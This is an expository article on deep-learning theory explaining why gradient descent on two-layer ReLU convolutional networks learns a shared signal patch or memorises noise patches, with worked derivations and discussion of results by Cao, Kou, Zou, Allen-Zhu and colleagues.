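# Why gradient descent on a ReLU network learns the signal patch rather than the noise patches, and when it does not

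## The patch model, the network and the quantities to follow

A neural network with more weights than training examples can usually fit its training set in many ways, some of which are worthless on new data. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the training loss, ends at one of these solutions. With real photographs, it is hard to tell which kind of solution it has reached, because nobody can write down exactly which parts of a photograph a good rule should use. Theorists have therefore built artificial data in which they know which part of each input matters, and have worked out what gradient descent learns from it.

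Suppose a network must tell cars from cats, and each picture consists of two patches. One shows the car or cat, and the other shows something that happened to be next to it, such as a hedge or part of a road sign. The network can get every training picture right either by learning what cars and cats look like or by memorizing that the picture with a particular hedge was a car. Memorizing the hedge won't help it classify a new picture with a different hedge. In *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2021) motivate their data by saying that the label of an image usually depends on only part of it, and that the rest, which may show random objects or features of other classes, acts as noise.

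### The data, and two ways to fit it

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the cleanest version of the model. Each input has two patches, each a vector of d numbers.

- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The signal patch holds yμ, where μ is a fixed vector that is the same for every input. Cars carry +μ and cats carry −μ.
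- The noise patch holds a random vector ξ, drawn afresh for each input and independent of the label. It is Gaussian with variance σ_p² in every direction except along μ, where it is zero.
- Either patch may come first.

The noise is exactly perpendicular to μ only for convenience. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, drop this assumption and let the noise vary in all d directions. They also flip each label with a small probability p.

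The squared length of ξ is a sum of about d squares that average σ_p² each, so in high dimension the length is close to σ_p√d. The signal-to-noise ratio is the length of the signal divided by this value, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d). Noise that is small in each coordinate can still be long. With σ_p = 1 and d = 100, a noise patch has length about 10, so a signal of length 5 has an SNR of 0.5.

Let ⟨a, b⟩ be the inner product of two vectors, the sum of the products of their coordinates. If we take the inner product of μ with each of the two patches and add the results, we get y‖μ‖², which has the correct sign on every input, training or new. A linear rule therefore solves the task perfectly, so the patch model is not a test of whether a network is powerful enough. But other solutions also fit the training set.

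To see one, take n training examples with noise vectors ξ_1, …, ξ_n and build a vector u from the noise alone:

u = Σ_i y_i ξ_i / ‖ξ_i‖²

On training example k, the inner product ⟨u, ξ_k⟩ equals y_k plus leftover terms of the form ±⟨ξ_i, ξ_k⟩/‖ξ_i‖². These terms are small because independent random vectors in high dimension are nearly perpendicular. Cao and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every squared length lies between half and one and a half times σ_p²d, and no two different noise vectors have an inner product above 2σ_p²√(d log(4n²/δ)). Each leftover term is then at most 4√(log(4n²/δ)/d), so n of them cannot outweigh y_k once d is well above n². For smaller d the formula for u may fail, but as long as d exceeds n the noise vectors are linearly independent, so the n equations ⟨u, ξ_k⟩ = y_k can be solved exactly.

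This rule classifies a new input correctly with probability 1/2. The vector u is perpendicular to μ, so the signal patch contributes nothing, and for a fresh ξ, ⟨u, ξ⟩ is Gaussian with mean zero and independent of the label.

Both rules have zero training error, so training error alone cannot distinguish them. When a network fits its training set completely and still predicts new data nearly as well as possible, the overfitting is called benign, an idea Kou and colleagues credit to a 2020 paper by Bartlett and colleagues on linear regression. When the fit is complete but the predictions are poor, the overfitting is harmful. If a tenth of the labels are flipped, even the best possible rule has an error of at least 10%. In one simulation by Kou and colleagues, with 20 training examples, d = 100, a signal of length 5, σ_p = 1 and a flip rate of 10%, the training loss went towards zero while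 the test error settled at that minimum of 0.1.

In the version without flipped labels, "overfitting" is perhaps too strong a word, because a network that has learned only μ also fits the training set without memorising anything. With flipped labels, such a network can't fit the training set, because the signal patch of a mislabelled example points to the opposite of its given label and only the noise patch can correct this.

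### Where the model came from

The idea that the order of learning decides what a network relies on slightly predates the two-patch model. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) studied inputs with two components, both informative about the label. In one component, a straight boundary separates the classes, but the data are so noisy that finding the boundary takes many examples. The other component points in one of three nearby directions, with the middle one labelled +1 and the outer two −1. No linear rule can classify it correctly, but a small ReLU network can memorise it quickly.

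In a simplified statement of their result, a fifth of the examples have only the noisy component, a fifth have only the memorisable one, and the rest have both. With a small learning rate, the network memorises the three directions first. The examples that contain them then have little loss left, so the network has to learn the noisy component from the remaining fifth. With a large initial learning rate, it learns the noisy component first, from four fifths of the data, and generalises better. Both components are related to the label, so neither is noise in the later sense, but the same mechanism applies. Learning one component first reduces the loss that would have driven the network to learn the other.

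In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) study inputs with many patches, of which a few hold features of the class and most hold noise or faint traces of other features. Each class has more than one feature, as a car has headlights, wheels and windows. They describe the setting as a scaled-down version of image classification by a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights all over an image. In their analysis, the network quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify most of the training set correctly, and then memorises the remaining examples by fitting their noise.

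Zou and colleagues reduced this to one feature patch and one noise patch to compare gradient descent with Adam, a method that rescales the step for each weight separately. Their noise is sparse (most coordinates are zero) and contains a weak reversed copy of the signal, −αyμ in our notation. A network that fits the noise patches therefore learns a rule that is both useless and wrong about the signal. Cao and colleagues removed the reversed copy and the sparsity, leaving plain Gaussian noise. Most results on which patch the network learns use this last version or a close variant.

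### The network and one step of training

The network has two layers. The first consists of 2m neurons, each with its own weight vector w of length d. Every neuron looks at both patches separately with the same weights, so it has no way of knowing in advance which patch holds the signal. The second layer stays fixed throughout training: half of the neurons enter the output with weight +1/m and the other half with −1/m. Write j = +1 or j = −1 for the group a neuron belongs to. The output is then

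f(x) = (1/m) Σ_(j=+1) [φ(⟨w, yμ⟩) + φ(⟨w, ξ⟩)] − (1/m) Σ_(j=−1) [φ(⟨w, yμ⟩) + φ(⟨w, ξ⟩)]

with one term for each neuron, and the network predicts the sign of f. Fixing the second layer gives each neuron a permanent job. A neuron in the positive group can only raise the output, so it is useful if it responds to cars, and one in the negative group is useful if it responds to cats.

The function φ is the activation. Plain ReLU is φ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Polynomial ReLU raises this to a power, φ(z) = max(0, z)^q. Cao and colleagues take q above 2, and Kou and colleagues treat the plain case q = 1. Allen-Zhu and Li use a hybrid that is polynomial near zero and linear beyond a small threshold. The slope of φ matters for training. For positive z, the polynomial version has slope q·z^(q−1), which is tiny when z is tiny, while plain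 ReLU always has slope 1. Both have slope zero when z is negative.

Training starts from random weights, each drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ_0, and minimises the average logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y_i f(x_i))), over the training set. The derivative of this loss gives every example a weight

g_i = 1/(1 + exp(y_i f(x_i)))

which is close to 1/2 at the start, when the output is nearly zero, and falls towards 0 as the network comes to classify the example correctly by a wide margin. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes a neuron in group j as follows:

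w ← w + (η/nm) Σ_i g_i φ′(⟨w, y_i μ⟩) · j μ + (η/nm) Σ_i g_i φ′(⟨w, ξ_i⟩) · j y_i ξ_i

The label y_i cancels in the signal term because the loss and the patch y_i μ each contribute a factor of y_i, and y_i² = 1. The noise patches don't contain the label, so the factor from the loss remains in the noise term.

So each step adds only a multiple of μ and a multiple of each training noise vector. A neuron's weight vector is always its random starting point plus a combination of these n + 1 fixed vectors. With d = 1,000 and n = 200, it never changes in the 799 dimensions orthogonal to them.

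This is the observation behind the signal-noise decomposition of Cao and colleagues. They write a neuron after t steps as

w_t = w_0 + j γ μ/‖μ‖² + Σ_i ρ_i ξ_i/‖ξ_i‖²

Here γ is the signal coefficient, the amount of μ that training has added, and ρ_i is the noise coefficient for training example i. Every neuron has its own set, all starting at zero. Putting this form into the update and matching the multiples of each vector gives

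γ ← γ + (η/nm) ‖μ‖² Σ_i g_i φ′(⟨w, y_i μ⟩)

ρ_i ← ρ_i + (η/nm) ‖ξ_i‖² g_i φ′(⟨w, ξ_i⟩) · j y_i

The first line contains a sum over examples and the squared length of the signal. The second contains a single example and the squared length of its noise patch, about σ_p²d. Much of the later argument about which patch the network learns is a comparison of these two lines.

Dividing by squared length allows the coefficients to be read as inner products. When the noise is perpendicular to μ, the signal correlation ⟨w, jμ⟩ is exactly its starting value plus γ. The noise correlation ⟨w, ξ_i⟩ is its starting value plus ρ_i and small cross terms from the other noise vectors.

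Cao and colleagues track the coefficients rather than the correlations, which are almost the same, because each coefficient moves in only one direction. No term in the update for γ is negative, so γ never falls, even for a neuron that starts out pointing the wrong way. If a neuron in the positive group responds to cats, gradient descent reduces the loss on the cat examples by moving the neuron towards +μ. Likewise, ρ_i can only rise when the example's label matches the neuron's group, and can only fall when it does not. A falling ρ_i soon stops, because the activation has zero slope once the correlation is negative. The noise correlations can move in either direction because of the cross terms.

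Part of this fails when labels are flipped, because a mislabelled example decreases γ. Kou and colleagues therefore have to prove separately that γ still increases. They show that the weights g_i of different examples stay within a constant factor of each other, so the correctly labelled majority outweighs the mislabelled examples.

### Following the best neuron

There are 2m neurons with n + 1 coefficients each, and they all affect one another through the weights g_i. Early proofs cut this down to two numbers. Zou and colleagues define, for each group j, the maximum signal correlation

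Λ = the largest ⟨w, jμ⟩ over all neurons in the group

and the maximum noise correlation

Γ = the largest ⟨w, ξ_i⟩ over all neurons in the group and all training examples with label j.

Examples with the other label can be left out of Γ, because training pushes their noise correlations down in this group.

Tracking only the largest correlation is enough because the activation is polynomial. With q = 3 its slope is 3z², so a neuron whose correlation is twice as large gains four times as much in the same step. Zou and colleagues compare this to tensor power iteration, a numerical method with updates of the form x ← x + ηC·x^(q−1), in which a slight advantage in starting value or growth rate makes one sequence far larger than another. The output then raises the correlations to the power q, which widens the gap. By the time the network has learned anything, one or a few neurons supply most of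 its output, and the rest can be ignored.

The argument fails for plain ReLU because every active neuron has slope 1 whatever its correlation. No neuron outgrows the others, so the best one is a poor guide to the total. Kou and colleagues give this as the reason they needed a different method, one that controls the coefficients of all neurons together.

Zou and colleagues simulated the polynomial case with q = 3, 200 examples, d = 1,000 and 20 neurons in each group. Under gradient descent, the best neuron's signal correlation rose and then levelled off, while the noise curve stayed close to its starting value. The noise curve shows the best neuron's correlation with the least memorised example rather than Γ, so a low curve alone does not rule out that some other examples were memorised. Their theorem is stronger here because it bounds Γ itself.

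### What "aligned with the signal" can mean

Saying that a trained network has "learned the signal" can mean at least three things. It can mean that Λ is larger than Γ, so that some neuron responds to the signal more strongly than any neuron responds to the noise of any training example. A stricter meaning is that the network has hardly learned the noise, meaning that every noise coefficient is still no larger than the chance correlations at random initialisation, which are of order σ_0σ_p√d. It can also mean only that the network predicts correctly on new data, whatever its weights are.

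In the setting of Cao and colleagues, these three claims hold or fail together. Their theorem for a strong enough signal lists them separately: the largest γ reaches a constant size, every noise coefficient stays at the accidental level up to logarithmic factors, and the test loss is small. Their theorem for a signal that is too weak reverses all three, although the training loss still goes to zero. Someone who read only this paper might therefore mistake the three claims for one.

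In the plain ReLU network of Kou and colleagues, the noise coefficient of every example reaches at least 2 early in training, in each neuron of the matching group that its noise patch activated at the start. The network has therefore memorised the noise. The signal coefficient is of order SNR² times the sum of a neuron's positive noise coefficients. Since the theorem also assumes a dimension so high that n·SNR² is small, γ stays below a small constant, and the noise correlations on the training set are larger than the signal correlation. Yet if the signal is not too weak, the test error comes close to p, the lowest error any rule can achieve with flipped labels.

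A new input contains the same μ as the training inputs, so γ contributes in full. Its noise patch ξ is new, and the overlap with each stored noise vector, ⟨ξ_i, ξ⟩/‖ξ_i‖², is only about 1/√d in size and random in sign. If a neuron has stored n noise vectors with coefficients of size ρ, their contributions on the new input add up to roughly ρ√(n/d). When d is much larger than n, this can be far smaller than γ even if ρ is larger than γ. Showing that Λ outgrows Γ is therefore one way, but not the only way, to show that a network is right on new data.

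## The first explanation: a race in which the larger correlation grows faster

With polynomial ReLU and q above 2, a correlation that is already large grows much faster than a small one. All correlations start small because the initial weights are small, and they start growing at the same time. Allen-Zhu and Li, Zou et al., and Cao et al. explain what the network learns by which correlation becomes large first. When one does, the example weights g_i fall, so the correlations that are still small nearly stop growing.

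### How a single correlation grows

Early in training the output is close to zero, so every g_i is close to 1/2. Take a neuron in the positive group whose correlation with μ is positive, and call this correlation x. On a car, the signal patch is +μ and the activation has slope q·x^(q−1). On a cat, the signal patch is −μ, the inner product is negative and the slope is zero. So about n/2 of the examples push the neuron, all of them towards +μ, and the update for the signal correlation becomes

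x ← x + C_s·x^(q−1), with C_s = ηq‖μ‖²/(4m)

The same neuron also has a correlation with the noise patch of each car in the training set. If we ignore the small cross terms, only one example pushes each of these:

x ← x + C_n·x^(q−1), with C_n = ηqσ_p²d/(2nm)

The two updates have the same form and differ only in the constant and in the starting value x_0. To see how long a correlation takes to become large, replace the steps by continuous time, which gives dx/dt = C·x^(q−1). Dividing both sides by x^(q−1) and integrating from 0 to t gives

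1/x_0^(q−2) − 1/x(t)^(q−2) = (q−2)·C·t

and therefore

x(t) = x_0 / (1 − t/T)^(1/(q−2)), with T = 1/((q−2)·C·x_0^(q−2))

The solution goes to infinity at time T. This doesn't happen in real training, because the g_i fall once the output is large, but the formula is accurate until then. The correlation reaches a fixed size A at time T·(1 − (x_0/A)^(q−2)), which is almost T if x_0 is much smaller than A. So T is approximately when the correlation reaches any constant size, such as 1, that is large enough to affect the output.

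For q = 3 the solution is x_0/(1 − t/T). A correlation that starts at 0.01 takes 0.5T to reach 0.02, 0.9T to reach 0.1, and 0.99T to reach 1. It stays close to its starting value for most of that time, so another correlation with a somewhat longer T can still be near its own starting value when the faster one reaches 1.

The restriction to q > 2 matters because at q = 2 the growth is exponential, and the arrival time, log(1/x_0)/C, depends only logarithmically on the starting value.

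Training takes discrete steps, and C drifts because the g_i change. Proofs handle both by splitting the growth into doublings. With q = 3, a correlation that grows from 2^k·x_0 to 2^(k+1)·x_0 must gain 2^k·x_0 at a rate of at least C·(2^k·x_0)² per step, which takes at most about 1/(C·2^k·x_0) steps. This bound halves with each doubling, so all the doublings take at most about 2/(C·x_0) steps in total, within a factor of two of the continuous answer. The first doubling accounts for half of this total.

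*Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning* (2022) uses this argument for sequences whose growth per step lies between two multiples of x², and cites Allen-Zhu and Li for the general version. A lemma in *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2022), which studies networks that learn without labels, lets the constant vary from step to step and again shows that the accumulated growth scales as an inverse power of x_0. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025) replaces the doublings with smaller factors 1 + ζ and compares the arrival times of two sequences directly.

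### Tensor power iteration

These papers call the technique the tensor power method, after an algorithm for decomposing a symmetric tensor, a cube-shaped array of numbers. Suppose the array is a sum of terms λ_k·a_k⊗a_k⊗a_k, where the a_k are perpendicular unit vectors that we want to recover. The algorithm starts from some vector v, multiplies the array by v along two of its three sides to get a new vector, rescales that vector to length 1, and repeats the process with it. *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* (2015) uses this algorithm, which it credits to Anandkumar and colleagues, as part of a way to train neural networks without gradient descent.

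If c_k is the inner product of v with a_k, one iteration turns c_k into λ_k·c_k², apart from the rescaling, which affects all components equally. Each iteration therefore squares the product λ_k·c_k. If this product is 10% larger for one component than for another, the ratio between the two products grows from 1.1 to 1.21 after one iteration, 1.46 after two and about 200,000 after seven.

With the tensor, the component with the largest λ_k·c_k at the start comes to dominate, so a large initial c_k can make up for a smaller λ_k. If the tensor were an ordinary matrix, c_k would become λ_k·c_k, and the component with the largest λ_k would dominate from almost any start.

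Gradient descent on the patch model is a gradual version of this, because each step adds a small multiple of x² to x instead of replacing x with it. The same rule determines which correlation wins. When q = 3, the correlation with the largest C·x_0 has the shortest T, and for general q it is the one with the largest C·x_0^(q−2).

### Which correlation arrives first

It remains to put in the constants and starting values for the signal and the noise.

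From the two formulas above, the signal's rate is larger than the noise's by

C_s/C_n = (n/2)·‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d) = (n/2)·SNR²

The factor n/2 is there because half of the training examples push the signal correlation in the same direction, while each noise vector appears in only one example.

The inner product of random starting weights with a fixed vector is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σ_0 times the vector's length. The signal correlation therefore starts at around σ_0‖μ‖ and a noise correlation at around σ_0σ_p√d. The ratio of the first to the second is the SNR. In the cases of interest, the signal is shorter than the noise, so its correlation starts out smaller.

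The arrival time is inversely proportional to C·x_0^(q−2), so

T_noise/T_signal = (n/2)·SNR² · SNR^(q−2) = (n/2)·SNR^q

The noise correlations take (n/2)·SNR^q times as long to become large as the signal correlation. If this ratio is well above 1, the signal correlation becomes large while the noise correlations are still close to their initial values. If it is well below 1, the opposite happens.

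Take n = 200 training examples, d = 40,000, σ_p = 1 and q = 3. A noise patch then has a length of about 200.

| SNR | Length of μ | Signal rate ÷ noise rate | Signal start ÷ noise start | Noise time ÷ signal time | Growth of the slower one at the faster one's arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 | noise: 9% |
| 0.3 | 60 | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | noise: 59% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | signal: fivefold |
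| 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | signal: 11% |

At an SNR of 0.5, the signal correlation starts at half the size of a noise correlation but becomes large much sooner, because its rate is 25 times as large. With m = 20 neurons in each group, σ_0 = 0.0001 and η = 1/40,000, the signal correlation starts at 0.01 and becomes large after about 10,700 steps. A noise correlation starts at 0.02 and would need about 133,000 steps. By the time the signal correlation is large, the noise correlation has grown by about 9%, to 0.02/(1 − 1/12.5) ≈ 0.0217.

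At an SNR of 0.1, the two rates are equal, and the noise correlation becomes large first only because it starts ten times larger. If growth did not depend on size, the two correlations would grow by equal amounts and the gap between them would stay the same.

The break-even point is SNR = (2/n)^(1/q), which is about 0.22 in this example. More data lowers it. At an SNR of 0.2, the noise arrives first with 200 examples, but with 400 the time ratio is 1.6 and the signal arrives first. A higher power q raises the break-even point, to about 0.32 for q = 4, because the signal starts behind and the starting value matters more when q is higher.

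This calculation drops constants and logarithms, some of which matter at these sizes. A network has many neurons, and the race depends on the largest starting value among them. For the signal, this is the largest of 20 draws, typically about 1.9 standard deviations above zero. The same holds for the noise patch of any one car, so the correction cancels. But there are about 100 cars, and the largest starting value across all neurons and cars is the largest of 2,000 draws, at about 3.4 standard deviations. For that one noise patch, the time ratio at an SNR of 0.5 is about 7 instead of 12.5, so the network still learns the signal first. Nearer the break-even point, the network could learn a few noise patches before the signal, though not the typical one. It would then memorise those few examples and learn the signal from the rest.

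### The theorems

Zou and colleagues prove a version of this for their sparse data, using the maximum correlations Λ and Γ. For each group of neurons, Λ reaches constant size, up to logarithms, after a number of steps that scales as σ_0^(2−q), the same power of the starting size as in the formula for T. Until Λ has reached constant size for both groups, Γ remains of order σ_0, again up to logarithms. At that point, some neuron has learned the signal and no neuron has learned the noise patch of any example.

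Their setting is easy for gradient descent. The signal has length 1 and the noise patches are shorter by a logarithmic factor, so the signal starts roughly level with the noise or ahead of it, and it also has n/2 examples pushing it. By the formula above, a much weaker signal would have been enough. They were interested in the contrast with Adam, which learns the noise on the same data. The weak reversed copy of the signal in their noise patches pushes the signal correlation down, but this push is multiplied by a small factor α and depends on the slope at the noise correlations, which stays tiny as long as Γ does.

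Cao and colleagues treat signals of any strength, and their two theorems cover both sides of the threshold.

- If n·SNR^q is at least a constant times logarithmic factors, then with probability at least 1 − 1/d gradient descent reaches a step at which the training loss is at most ε and the test loss is at most 6ε + exp(−n²). The network has learned the signal and hardly any of the noise.
- If 1/(n·SNR^q) is at least a constant times logarithmic factors, then with the same probability the training loss again falls to ε, but the test loss stays at a constant. For every training example some neuron has a noise coefficient of constant size, and no γ exceeds order σ_0‖μ‖.

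For comparison, a network that outputs zero on every input has a logistic loss of log 2, about 0.69.

The training times in the two theorems also match the race. In the signal theorem, the first term of the bound is m/(ησ_0^(q−2)‖μ‖^q), which is T_signal without its constant. In the noise theorem, it is nm/(ησ_0^(q−2)(σ_p√d)^q), which is T_noise. Dividing the noise term by the signal term gives n·SNR^q. Both bounds also include a term for the time needed to bring the training loss from a constant down to ε.

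The two results together are stronger evidence for the race than the positive result alone. If Cao and colleagues had shown only that a strong signal gets learned, the condition might have been an artefact of the proof. Since the opposite outcome holds when the condition fails by more than logarithmic factors, n·SNR^q is the right quantity, at least for this data and this activation. The signal theorem also holds when n is only a power of log d, and Cao and colleagues note that standard generalisation bounds give no information with so few examples.

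However, the theorems apply only when d is extremely large, and they don't cover the worked example. For q = 3, d must be at least of order m⁴n⁴. With 200 training examples, n⁴ alone is 1.6 billion, while d in the worked example is 40,000. The constants in the proofs also rule out the worked example. The signal proof for q = 3 requires n·SNR³ to exceed 4,096 times several logarithmic factors, but n·SNR³ is 25 at an SNR of 0.5. The noise proof requires n·SNR³ to be below about 0.005 divided by further logarithmic factors, but it is 0.2 at an SNR of 0.1.

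Cao and colleagues draw the region between the two theorems as a slim band, which is fair in the limit they study, where constants do not matter. With the explicit numbers above, however, the band spans nearly a factor of 100 in SNR, even before the logarithms are included. These constants come from inequalities chosen for convenience rather than tightness, so they shouldn't be read as predictions of where the change occurs. At realistic sizes, the estimate that the break-even point is near (2/n)^(1/q) comes from the heuristic calculation, not the theorem.

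The race also depends on the weights moving a long way. Much earlier theory studied the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network is almost a linear function of them. In that regime the slope at each patch hardly changes during training, so a correlation can't grow faster as it gets larger. Cao and colleagues stress that their analysis is outside this regime.

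### Why the lead lasts once the loss begins to fall

The calculation so far assumed that every g_i stays near 1/2, which holds only until the first correlation becomes large. After that, each g_i depends on all the neurons, and the noise coefficients can keep rising while any loss remains. Gradient descent must run for much longer to bring the loss close to zero, so we still need to explain why the noise coefficients don't catch up with the signal coefficients.

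Cao and colleagues split training into two stages. The first lasts until the largest γ in each group reaches 2. During this stage the output stays bounded, so each relevant g_i lies between two positive constants. Replacing g_i with these constants decouples the coefficients, and the proof then compares their growth using one-sided bounds.

Suppose all noise coefficients are still below half of σ_0σ_p√d. The noise correlations are then close to their starting size, so one step can add only a small known amount to each coefficient. Adding up these amounts shows that the coefficients stay below this level for a number of steps, which Cao and colleagues call T_1^+. For the signal, they use the inequality x^(q−1) ≥ x_0^(q−2)·x to bound the growth from below by an exponential with a fixed rate. This bound ignores the acceleration, which loosens the time estimate by only a logarithmic factor, and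 shows that γ reaches 2 by some step T_1. The condition on n·SNR^q makes T_1 at most half of T_1^+.

When the noise is stronger, signal and noise switch roles in the proof. The signal correlations at most double in the time it takes the noise coefficients of all n examples to reach 2.

The second stage needs a different argument, because the g_i now shrink at their own pace. The idea is to show that there is only a limited amount of loss left to drive any further learning. Cao and colleagues choose a set of target weights that fits the training data through the signal alone, namely the starting weights plus a large multiple of jμ in each neuron. They then show that each step of gradient descent reduces the squared distance to this target by at least

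η·((2q − 1)·L − ε)

where L is the current training loss. The proof uses the fact that multiplying all weights by a number c multiplies the output of a polynomial ReLU network by c^q. A squared distance cannot become negative, so the losses added up over the whole second stage are at most of order m³/(η‖μ‖²).

This limit also applies to the noise. The weight g_i of an example is never larger than its loss, so the total increase in a noise coefficient is at most proportional to the total loss times the slope at the current noise correlation. That slope is of order β^(q−1), where β = σ_0σ_p√d is the size of a noise correlation at the start. A noise coefficient can therefore gain at most about m²·SNR^(−2)·β^(q−1) in the second stage. With a small enough σ_0 this is less than β/2, so the bound on the noise coefficients at most doubles. The slope is so small that the remaining loss is far too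 little for the noise to catch up.

Each neuron's component orthogonal to μ is still about as short as it was at the start, which also bounds the loss on new data. The neuron's inner product with a fresh noise patch is Gaussian with a standard deviation of order σ_0σ_p√d, and with overwhelming probability it is below 1/2 for all neurons. The output on a new input then differs by at most 1 from the output on a training example with the same label, so the test loss is at most a few times the training loss.

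Zou and colleagues also use two stages, but they have to account for weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. In the first stage, called pattern learning, the decay is too weak to matter. In the second, it stops the weights from growing, and gradient descent settles near a point where the decay balances the gradient of the loss. They prove that Λ then stays at constant order and Γ at order σ_0, however long training continues.

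The decay has to be weak for this to work. It shrinks a correlation x at a rate proportional to x, while the data increase it at a rate proportional to x^(q−1), which is much smaller when x is small. With too much decay, all correlations would shrink to zero instead of growing.

In both papers every training example contains the same signal, so learning it lowers the loss on all examples together. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, by contrast, each class has two features, and some inputs show only one of them clearly. Suppose the network learns one feature and still misclassifies a tenth of the examples. The other examples now have almost no loss, so they contribute almost nothing to learning the remaining feature. The n/2 in the formula must then be replaced by the number of examples that contain the remaining feature and still have substantial loss, which is ten times smaller. In the example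 above, the time ratio would fall from 12.5 to 1.25.

In their setting, the network then fits the noise instead of the second feature, which it never learns. If a fraction s of all inputs clearly shows only one feature, the test error is between 0.49s and 0.51s, because about half of these inputs show the feature the network didn't learn. Which feature the network learns first depends largely on the random starting weights.

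### The objection that nobody uses this activation

Practical networks rarely raise the ReLU to a power, and almost never to a power above 2. If the race occurred only when the output grew as the cube of a correlation, it would explain little about networks in use.

Allen-Zhu and Li's hybrid activation, which they call smoothed ReLU, answers part of this. It is defined by a power q and a small threshold ϱ:

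- for z ≤ 0, it is 0;
- for z between 0 and ϱ, it is z^q/(qϱ^(q−1));
- for z ≥ ϱ, it is z − (1 − 1/q)ϱ.

The slope is (z/ϱ)^(q−1) below the threshold and 1 above it, so the pieces join smoothly. For large inputs the function is an ordinary ReLU shifted slightly to the right. The paper uses q = 4 for simplicity, but its results hold for any constant q of 3 or more.

The signal still wins the race because most of it takes place below the threshold. In the earlier example, the SNR is 0.5, the signal correlation starts at 0.01 and the noise correlation at 0.02. Suppose the activation is smoothed ReLU with q = 3 and ϱ = 0.1, and time is measured in units of the signal's arrival time under pure cubic growth. The signal correlation reaches the threshold after 0.9, then grows at a constant speed and takes another 0.9 to get from 0.1 to 1. The linear part nearly doubles the time to reach 1, but the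 noise correlation grows only 17% in that time, to 0.02/(1 − 1.8/12.5), or about 0.023. This is still far below the threshold, and the activation's slope there is about 0.05, compared with 1 for the signal.

Apart from its role in the race, the flat part near zero suppresses faint traces of other features in Allen-Zhu and Li's setting. Each input has k² patches, where k is the number of classes, and each patch can contain traces of size up to k^(−1.5). Summed over all patches, these traces can reach √k, or 10 with 100 classes, while the real feature contributes about 1. A linear rule adds up all the traces, but a neuron with smoothed ReLU barely responds to them because each one is small. Allen-Zhu and Li give this as their reason for wanting an activation that is linear for large inputs and much smaller for small ones.

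So the unusual growth of z^q for large z does not produce the result, and this part of the objection fails. The race does need a small slope for small correlations, and starting correlations below the threshold ϱ. Allen-Zhu and Li set σ_0 = 1/√k and let ϱ be one over a power of log k, which guarantees that the correlations start below the threshold when k is very large. With 100 classes, σ_0 is 0.1, while 1/log k is about 0.22 and 1/(log k)² is about 0.05, so whether they start below it depends on the power.

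Plain ReLU is the limit of smoothed ReLU as the threshold ϱ goes to zero. For any given starting weights, every positive correlation is above the threshold once ϱ is small enough. The size of a correlation then no longer affects how fast it grows, and the signal's remaining advantage is the difference in rates, (n/2)·SNR², which doesn't depend on the power q.

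## The second explanation: every example pushes the signal, and only one pushes each noise vector

With plain ReLU, every active patch has slope 1, so the factor x^(q−1) drops out of the two early updates, which become

x ← x + η‖μ‖²/(4m) for the signal correlation

x ← x + ησ_p²d/(2nm) for a noise correlation

Each correlation now grows by a fixed amount per step. In the earlier network, with n = 200, d = 40,000, σ_p = 1, m = 20 and η = 1/40,000, a noise correlation gains 1/8,000 per step and takes about 8,000 steps to reach 1. If it starts at 0.02 instead of 0.01, it gets there 80 steps sooner. With a cubic activation, the same doubling of the starting value would halve the time to reach 1.

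This makes the most difference when the signal is weak. Suppose μ has length 8, so the SNR is 0.04. In the cubic network, the noise correlations would become large more than 100 times sooner than the signal correlation. The weights g_i would then fall, and the signal correlation would stay near its starting value. With plain ReLU, the signal correlation grows at (n/2)·SNR² = 0.16 times the speed of a noise correlation, however small they are. By the time a noise correlation has grown by 2, the signal correlation has grown by 0.32. The network has fitted its training examples mostly through their noise patches, but it has also learned some of μ. Kou and colleagues show that this can be enough to classify new data.

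### Signal and noise in a fixed proportion

The growth rates above hold only for neurons that a patch activates, so it matters whether a neuron that responds to a noise patch at the start keeps responding to it. Consider a neuron in the group that matches the label of example i, and suppose ⟨w, ξ_i⟩ is positive. One step of gradient descent changes this correlation in three ways:

- The example's own noise patch adds (η/nm)·g_i·‖ξ_i‖², which is at least (η/nm)·g_i·σ_p²d/2.
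- The other noise patches overlap slightly with ξ_i. Together they shift the correlation by at most (η/nm)·g_max·n·σ_p²√d, up to logarithms, where g_max is the largest weight of any example.
- The signal patches also overlap slightly with ξ_i, because the noise in this version of the model is not exactly perpendicular to μ. They shift the correlation by at most (η/nm)·g_max·n·‖μ‖σ_p, again up to logarithms.

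The example's own push is proportional to d, and the pushes from the others are proportional to n√d and n‖μ‖. When d is large enough, the example's push is larger than the others combined, so the correlation rises and the neuron stays active at the next step. The same argument then applies at each later step of training. The argument requires that g_max not be vastly larger than g_i, which needs a separate proof.

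We can now compare the two kinds of coefficient in a single neuron. About half of the training examples have the label that matches its group, and the noise patches of about half of these activate it at the start. So about n/4 of its noise coefficients grow, each by (η/nm)·g·σ_p²d per step if all examples have the same weight g. Its signal coefficient grows by (η/nm)·(n/2)·g·‖μ‖², because half of the examples have a signal patch that activates it. Dividing the second by the sum of the first gives

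γ / Σ_i ρ_i = 2‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d) = 2·SNR²

where the sum includes only the positive noise coefficients. The weight g has cancelled, so the ratio stays the same as the loss falls and learning slows down. The count of n/2 relies on all cars sharing one vector, and it would be different for XOR labels, where examples of one class can have different signal vectors.

Kou and colleagues prove that this ratio is of order SNR² for every neuron throughout training. The proof covers any training time that is polynomial in n, m, d, 1/ε and 1/η, where ε is the target training loss. It fixes the ratio only up to a constant factor, which lies between about 1/1,300 and 2,400, although the simple count suggests that the factor stays much closer to 2.

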